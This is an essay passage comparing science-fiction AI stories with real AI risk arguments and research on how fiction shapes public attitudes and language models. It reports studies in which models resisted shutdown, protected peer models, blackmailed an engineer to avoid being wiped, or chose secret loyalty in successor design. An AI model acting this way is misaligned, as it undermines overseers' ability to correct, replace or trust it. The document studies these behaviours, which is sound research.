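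The paper's conclusions apply to machines that pursue a fixed score. Such a machine isn't automatically willing to be corrected, and the simple ways of making it willing go wrong. The calculations don't describe a present-day chatbot, because developers don't give a language model a single number to maximise for 100 days. They train it on a huge amount of text and then on examples and feedback, and it may learn to accept correction much as it learns to be polite.

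### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Although Yudkowsky, who co-wrote "Corrigibility", is among the best-known people to have predicted disaster from AI, he had earlier warned people not to argue from films. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), he complained about discussions of AI that begin with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Events in a film happen because a writer chose them, so they aren't evidence of what will happen. He thought a film was a bad place even to start, because it draws attention to one possible future out of a vast number before anyone has given a reason for picking that one.

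Fiction also tends to give machines human motives. Bostrom quotes a later passage by Yudkowsky about old pulp magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently didn't consider whether a giant insect would be attracted to a woman. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young, while an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

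Yudkowsky's warning also applies to comforting stories. Data is loyal to his captain, and Asimov's engineers usually fix the problem by the last page, but neither is evidence about real androids or engineers.

But a story can still be useful even if its events never happened. In "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him", the two Georges decide that they are the human beings whom robots should obey. A reader can check the wording of the Three Laws and see that this loophole exists. The reader can't learn from the story how likely a real machine would be to use such a loophole, and most arguments about AI are about likelihood.

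### Are the fears just stories?

Some sceptics think that the case for worrying about AI is itself a kind of horror story. The strongest recent version of this argument is the Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). It begins with an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his telling, OpenAI's GPT-4 hires a man online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and tells him that it has poor eyesight. Harari left out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account on the hiring site and supplied it with a false name.

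The essay finds a similar omission in a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about a chatbot that tried to avoid being replaced. In the transcripts the essay examines, researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and said that "nothing else matters". Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a different document, from Anthropic. The essay concludes that AI companies benefit from such stories because they make the product look powerful.

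These corrections are valuable, and anyone who repeats the anecdotes should include the instructions. They weaken the claim that the models wanted anything more than they weaken the claim about instrumental goals, which has always been about machines that people have given an aim. Hinton made this reply himself, saying that an agent able to form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to achieve "the goals we gave it".

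Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that this argument is very old and has a mistaken picture of intelligence. People asked for a cup of coffee, she said, don't try to gather all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. She is right about people, but they want many things besides the coffee, including to stay out of prison, while the chess machine's only goal is to win. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, has used the same errand to argue the opposite, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A person fetching coffee does step out of the way of a bus. Together, the examples suggest that the danger depends on how much else a machine takes into account, which is an open question about any particular machine.

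Mitchell also likes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that people who imagine a machine pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences are really describing a big corporation. That may well explain where the picture comes from, but it doesn't make the picture less worrying. A corporation has no feelings either, and Chiang's point is that corporations do a lot of damage.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has a deeper objection, that a system can care about surviving only if its existence is precarious and it has to keep itself going, as a living cell does. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works and loses its skills when it doesn't. Such a robot, asked to do a job, might suggest waiting until tomorrow. A language model's continued existence doesn't depend on what it writes, so it has nothing at stake, and Quanta Magazine concludes that self-preservation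 can't be just a subgoal.

This may be right about caring, but a chess program defends its king without caring about it, and its opponent still has to deal with the defence. In the same essay, Mitchell concedes that an AI system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing". Whether machines have desires therefore matters less to whether we can control them than to what we owe them.

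In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows his argument, while members of his audiences have stood up red in the face to reject it. That a child can follow the argument shows that its logic is simple, but not that real machines meet its conditions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) takes the argument to be that a machine's goals "will always justify the means", which is a stronger claim than Omohundro needs. His argument works if nobody has succeeded in telling the machine which means are off limits.

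Many people probably did inherit their fear of AI from fiction. Someone whose only reason for fearing AI is *The Terminator* has no good reason to fear it. But where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true, so the stories of the golem and the broom neither strengthen nor refute the chess argument.

### Refusal and alliance in present systems

The nearest evidence about real machines is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), which found that leading models in tests acted to protect themselves or other models from shutdown, though nobody had told them to protect other models. This weakens the essay's conclusion that we need to fear such behaviour only if we tell models to do it.

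Omohundro's argument doesn't predict this result either. His chess machine resists being switched off because that would stop it from doing its assigned task, but the models in these tests put the other model ahead of their assigned task. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports some possible explanations from the researchers. The models might be following patterns in human data, since people protect those they care about and even strangers, or they might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". If the first explanation is right, Bostrom's point about alien minds applies less well to language models than to the machines he had in mind in 2012, because people wrote the text the models learned from, including some science fiction.

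In the stories, alliance usually means an army or a merger. The practical worry in 2026 is about the AI systems that developers increasingly use to check other AI systems. The researchers warned, in Rogelberg's account, that a model might be reluctant to report another's failures or recommend shutting it down. Among the fictional alliances, this most resembles the unwitting one in "Little Lost Robot". A model could fail to report problems because it is a poor checker, without plotting anything, and the people who rely on it may not find out.

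### Copies and successors

Multiplication can mean two things in AI, and they call for different remedies. One is copying. A language model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can duplicate it. Companies routinely run many copies of a model to serve their customers. These copies don't multiply by themselves as Cookling's crabs do. Each running copy needs chips and electricity, which people mostly own and pay for.

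If a model copied its file to a computer its developers don't control, switching off the original would no longer stop it, much as splitting Goethe's broom didn't stop the broom. The model still wouldn't be a self-reproducing machine in von Neumann's sense, because it wouldn't build the computer. Guarding the file is the main protection against copying, but it isn't complete, since a rival can also train a new model on an existing model's answers. Engineers call this distillation, and it roughly resembles Wiener's scheme for copying a machine from its behaviour.

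AI systems can also multiply by building their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the company based its estimate on ratings from its own models. Victor Frankenstein feared a race of beings like the creature, whereas the next model may be quite unlike Claude and is meant to be more capable.

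The closest story is Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", where each machine brain helps to design the next until nobody can check the result. Butler's account is also close, since people and machines breed new machines together. The risk in both is that people gradually stop understanding what they are making. A model that helps to build the next one could also pass on a flaw, which is why Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to make its successors corrigible too.

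Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation for the leading AI developers in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

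The wait slows development more when AI help has made development faster. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build each much stronger model and does no work on the next one during a 90-day wait. In 1,080 days it would build four models instead of six. If AI help cut the building time to 30 days, it would build nine instead of 36. In practice the wait would slow development less than this, because people and older models could keep working during it.

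Wiener would have recognised the purpose of the wait, since he thought the danger came from people and machines working at different speeds. Ninety days is useful only if the developer or its inspectors can learn what they need to know in that time. A company that waited alone would also lose ground to rivals, like the mill owner who refuses the new engine, which is a good reason to prefer a law to a voluntary wait. The law would also have to cover rivals in other countries, which will be harder to achieve.

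### Where the likeness fails

The stories are most misleading about motives. Frankenstein's creature is lonely, AM hates the people who made it, and Batty wants more life. The chess machine has no such feelings, yet it would disable its off switch however kindly its owners treated it. The stories could easily lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that a machine without feelings is safe or that kindness would prevent a revolt. Kindness might still matter for a machine that could suffer, but for the machine's sake rather than to prevent a revolt.

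The makers in the stories also have far fewer chances than real developers to study and correct what they make. Victor works alone and gets one attempt at the creature. Alquist has to learn what robots are made of by cutting up Damon. Developers can run the same test on a model thousands of times, look at its internal workings and train it again. But a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, a problem Victor didn't have, because his creature didn't hide what he would do.

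The takeovers also tend to be sudden. The historian Jill Lepore complains that the usual robot story skips the most interesting part, which is how the robots got so much power and, as Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* puts her question, "who gave it to them?" Her complaint is fair to *The Terminator* but not to the best of the older stories. In *R.U.R.* customers give the robots their work and governments later arm them, and in *Colossus* a president gives a computer control of the missiles on live television. On this point the older stories are closer to the present than the better-known films, because companies and governments are now deciding, one task at a time, how much to let AI systems do without asking anyone.

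## What the stories do to the public and to language models

Stories can change what people expect of real machines, even when they are poor evidence about them. They may also change the machines, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including science fiction and writing about it. Researchers have studied the effect on the public mostly by asking people questions. With language models, they can also train several on different texts and compare the results.

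### Britain in 2019

Cave and colleagues published their survey of 1,078 people in Britain in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. They used an online panel run by the market research firm GfK and weighted the answers to match the population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI went on to the remaining questions.

The researchers asked people to describe AI to a friend, and 622 did so. Of these, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition, such as a computer that learns or makes decisions, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Nearly 8 per cent expressed anxiety without being asked how they felt, some writing only "scary" or "creepy".

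People then rated, from 1 to 10, a statement for each of the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in their survey of 300 works. In the table, "excited" and "likely" mean a score of 8 or more, and "concerned" means 3 or less.

| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
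| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Alienation, the idea that people might come to prefer AI to one another, worried more people than uprising did, though fewer than half as many had heard of it. We would expect the opposite if familiar stories were the main cause of fear. People can apparently worry about an idea the first time they meet it. The comparison is rough, because the statements differ in much more than how well known they are. The researchers also admit that their statement about obsolescence mixed up losing jobs with losing relationships.

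Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. The researchers rightly draw no conclusion from so few mentions, and someone can pick up an idea from a film without naming it. The researchers didn't ask which films people had seen, so they couldn't check whether those who had seen more films were more afraid.

The hints about where people heard of an uprising are mixed. Forty-eight per cent of men had heard of the idea, against 39 per cent of women, perhaps because publishers and studios aimed science fiction at boys for so long. But people with less education and lower incomes were less likely to have heard of it, which surprised the researchers because tabloid newspapers often put a picture of the Terminator next to news about AI.

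Some of the anxiety could come from feeling powerless rather than from fiction. Nearly 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one of them wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

### The Terminator and Doraemon

The Royal Society's 2018 review of AI stories came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts. It contrasts the Terminator, the usual picture of an intelligent machine in Britain, with its counterpart in Japan, Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. According to a short summary of the review, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), Japanese stories more often present the machine as a friend or a tool.

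Comparing Japan with Britain can't show whether friendly cartoons made Japanese people fond of robots, because publishers also give readers the kind of robot they already like, and the two countries differ in many other ways. Nathalie Nevejans nevertheless concluded that the cartoons had this effect in her study for the European Parliament.

The review is more convincing on why Western stories are so gloomy. A world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story, and film studios prefer to repeat what has already sold. Journalists in a hurry use whatever picture readers will recognise.

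Participants in the Royal Society workshops worried that false fears would lead governments to regulate AI too heavily, or distract people from present problems such as biased decisions. The workshops didn't test these expert judgements. Some participants also thought fear had done some good in nuclear power by encouraging engineers to take safety seriously.

Later research weakens the worry about distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found in 2025 that apocalyptic warnings about AI did not make people less aware of its present harms. They studied warnings rather than films, but a film that people know is fiction seems unlikely to distract them more than a warning meant seriously.

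### Do films change people's minds?

*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a small early study, found preliminary evidence that people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. Critics of the Terminator might expect the opposite. *Bicentennial Man*, based on Asimov's story about the gentle robot Andrew, was among the films associated with positive attitudes.

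This doesn't show that the films had any effect. Suppose that 100 people like robots and 100 don't, and that 80 of those who like robots watch robot films but only 20 of the others do. Even if the films change nobody's mind, 80 per cent of viewers will like robots, compared with 20 per cent of non-viewers.

Following the same people over time lets researchers allow for the opinions those people started with. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues used an American panel survey to study changes in support for AI. Reading or watching technology news predicted such a change. Watching science fiction was related to it only under certain conditions, so any influence it had wasn't simple.

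Another approach is to measure people's views before and after they read a story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* did this with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and every story made readers more concerned about AI. This is good evidence of a short-term effect, but the stories were meant to communicate risks, and a person who is alarmed just after reading one may feel differently a month later.

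The most informative recent study, *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology. The researchers interviewed half in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected.

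The students described bad futures easily. When asked for one, a student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly vague or close to the present, such as better hospitals or a robot to wash the dishes. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, though only 15 said they liked it. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* despite never having seen it.

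Most students didn't expect these futures to unfold as the films show. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest generally saw some truth in it but thought it greatly exaggerated, and they put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few reacted against the films and became more hopeful about AI. Those in the later group relied less on films because they had used chatbots themselves.

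Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction limits what people can imagine more than it determines what they expect. Their separate questions about imagination and expectation support this distinction well. Their evidence that science fiction causes the limit is weaker, because they had no comparison group who had grown up without these films. Disaster may just be easier to describe than contentment, which several students gave as the reason films are gloomy.

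The researchers also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. Someone who hears that an AI system resisted being switched off may think of HAL and stop listening. This is the reverse of the usual complaint about science fiction, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. In a literature review, Pintér (2026), one of the two interviewers, likewise finds that science fiction's effect on the public is complex and depends heavily on context.

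### Models that read different things

A language model learns in pretraining to predict a large body of text. When someone then tells it that it is an AI assistant, it may respond as the AIs in that text would. If most of those AIs betray their makers, the model could behave worse because people expected it to. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. They trained the ordinary version on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For another version, they filtered out most text about AI. For the other two, they added about 1 per cent of machine-written documents to the ordinary text, with AIs behaving badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. These documents included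 news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots.

The researchers then gave each version thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' official goals or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The second choice counts as misaligned, and it combines refusal with the sort of multiplication that Victor Frankenstein feared.

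The questions came from articles and textbooks. The extra documents covered only the situations in the questions from articles. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Version | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

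The good examples had by far the largest effect. The model also did far better on the textbook questions, so the improvement didn't come only from having seen the answers. In many of the added documents the AI considers the bad action and explains why it won't take it. The filtered model's training data included very little about AIs in such a situation, so it had almost no examples to follow either way.

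The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random between the two actions would be misaligned half the time, and the version with added bad examples did no worse than that overall. The increase in misalignment also disappears on the textbook questions.

Filtering helped on both sets, but it removed far more than fiction. The filter targeted general discussion of AI, including news and research, as well as sinister machines like HAL, and it caught 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the stories.

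Companies also train their models further before releasing them, to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model with added bad examples now made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. The model with good examples was still the best. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

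These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the budget to train each version only once. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes tests of a similar method, which adds documents about good behaviour late in pretraining, on models with up to 110 billion parameters. The documents could steer a model's motives in simple cases. But when researchers wanted a model to follow several rules, it reliably learned only the rules they had demonstrated somewhere in its training. They concluded that public evidence doesn't yet show that the method can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful systems.

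### The blackmail test

Anthropic has tried the method on its own much larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why Claude had done badly in a blackmail test. In the test, the model reads and answers emails for an invented organisation. It learns from the emails that the organisation is going to wipe it, much as HAL learns by reading lips that the astronauts may disconnect it. The model also learns that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair.

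Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. Typically, the model explained that its goal was to serve American interests and that it couldn't do so once it was gone. The chess machine in Omohundro's argument reasons the same way, but here researchers had constructed the situation to tempt the model.

The researchers attributed this behaviour to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model could only reply. Once the model could send emails on its own, it acted on what it had learned in pretraining instead. The researchers had considered two other explanations, that the safety training had rewarded the behaviour by accident and that the model had picked it up while learning other skills.

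Part of the evidence comes from a related test in which Claude can sabotage cancer research. Claude often behaved badly under its own name, but it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. The researchers think that a different name makes the model less likely to stay in the character it was trained to play and more likely to draw on its ideas about AIs in general.

The researchers then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have) and on invented stories about AIs who live up to it. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the roughly 12,000 stories in one collection showed characters setting boundaries or coping calmly with criticism in ordinary difficult conversations.

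Fiction may be useful here because a narrator can explain why a character does something. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in their tests. The misalignment rate fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also contained good reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter, and acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

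These experiments are fairly good evidence that the safety training had a gap and that good stories help to fill it. The researchers also write that the model "most likely" got its bad expectations of AIs from science fiction, but this is an inference. Good stories could improve a model whose faults came from somewhere else, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

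A model could have learned to blackmail from many other sources. Thrillers and court reports are full of cornered people who do it, and AI researchers have written a great deal about machines that resist being switched off. A proper test of the inference would require training two large models that differed only in whether their training data included fiction about AI, then giving both the blackmail test. The experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closest, but its filter was too broad and its models were too small to be tested as autonomous agents.

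### Which characters a model imitates

*Story Imprinting* (2026) makes it harder to blame only stories about robots for how models behave. It trained models on 6,000 stories with only human characters, and the assistant took on those characters' traits. The assistant copied a helpful character rather than a dismissive one, and stories influenced it more when a character resembled it. The models also picked up preferences that the stories showed only through body language and manner.

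If this also holds for the far larger amounts of text in pretraining, the most frightening machines may not be the most influential. HAL is polite, knowledgeable and there to help, which makes it much more like a chatbot than Dneprov's crabs, which can't speak, or the Terminator, which seldom gives advice. A treacherous butler in a detective novel might also influence models, and a filter that looked for robots would miss him. Nobody has tested the influence of these characters.

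### Would a model open the doors?

A language model can recall a story without imitating it. For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton had a language model list 824 works, most of them fiction, and recall the moments when a machine made an important decision. The model turned these into 9,056 questions with good and bad answers. One question is what HAL should do when the astronaut wants to come back into the ship.

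People judged 264 of the answers, covering 51 of the questions, and the researchers kept those on which the judges agreed. The fictional machines had made an acceptable choice only 21.2 per cent of the time. A current model did so 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when it also had a constitution, which here was a list of rules that a model had drawn from the same kind of stories.

The figure for the fictional machines reflects how plots work more than how machines behave. If HAL opened the doors when Bowman asked, the film would lose a major scene. The questions also rely on the model's memory, which is sometimes wrong. For example, it recalled that Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, attacks humanity to preserve life on the planet. In the film, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself.

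The result for real models is more useful. The model could evidently draw on hundreds of stories about machines that do terrible things, and when asked, it usually chose differently from the machines in them. But it was choosing from a list, which is much easier than behaving well with access to somebody's email. A prompt designed to mislead it also cut the share of acceptable choices to 23.3 per cent, almost as low as for the fictional machines, though with a constitution the share stayed at 92.3 per cent.

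Some of the rules meant as a remedy keep the assumptions of the stories they came from. One that the model drew from *R.U.R.* reads, "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." In Čapek's play, people first gave the robots guns so that they could defend themselves against angry workers. The rule would have allowed this step, which taught the robots to fight. The researchers noticed that rules from science fiction tended to be based on an expectation of conflict, and they had a model look for problems in the rules and amend them.

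### Should writers change their stories?

Some campaigners want writers to produce more hopeful stories. The Future of Life Institute, which works on dangers from technology, grew tired of seeing its warnings illustrated with killer robots. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told *Scientific American*. The institute has run contests for stories set in a plausible, hopeful 2045. Vicsek and Pinter support such efforts because they think people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it hard to argue for one.

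That is a good reason to want more hopeful stories, but not to want fewer frightening ones. The Royal Society review concludes that trying to control what stories people tell is "neither achievable nor desirable". Hopeful stories can also mislead, and the review gives the example of the 1954 promise that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter, which critics were still quoting decades later. A writer who had to keep every machine well behaved could not have written *R.U.R.*, which shows better than most essays how people hand over control because it is convenient.

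Changing stories for the sake of language models makes even less sense for an individual author. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, about one four-millionth of the amount of text Tice and colleagues used for pretraining. They added 5 billion tokens of good examples to that text, as much as some 38,000 novels. A famous character accounts for more text than one book, since people quote and discuss the character for years, but hardly any author can plan on creating one.

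The same goes for people who publish warnings about AI. Some might worry that a model will learn from the warnings how to misbehave. The experiment with added bad examples gives them little reason to keep quiet, because the harm was small and further training more than reversed it. If they did keep quiet, the public and other researchers would not hear about the danger. They have more reason to withhold the details of a particular test. A model that has read about the blackmail test may recognise it, and then its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

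### What developers could do

Developers have a much stronger case for acting, because they already choose the text their models train on. They could filter out stories of treacherous machines, but a model that knew nothing about treachery would be less useful to people trying to prevent it, and probably worse at spotting it in another AI system. Adding examples of machines behaving well is easier and worked better in the experiment, though it lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the examples only near the end of pretraining.

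Tice and colleagues point out that someone with bad aims could use the same method to give a model bad values. A model might also learn to produce the right answers without acting on them when it matters. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence against this, since models that had learned the constitution better also blackmailed less. But they don't claim that stories can replace other safety training, or that their tests would catch every kind of bad behaviour.

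Developers also have to decide what a good machine does. The good answer to the question about the successor is to build one that follows the developers' goals, even if the model's own preferences are lost. After training on examples of thoughtful advice, Claude reasoned in the blackmail test that it should let the organisation wipe it. Many of the best-loved machines in fiction do the opposite. Data refuses to let Starfleet take him apart, and K defies Wallace, whose company made him, to save Deckard. Audiences admire both for it. A developer who trained a model on stories about admirable machines would have to leave out stories like these or teach the model why its own case is different.
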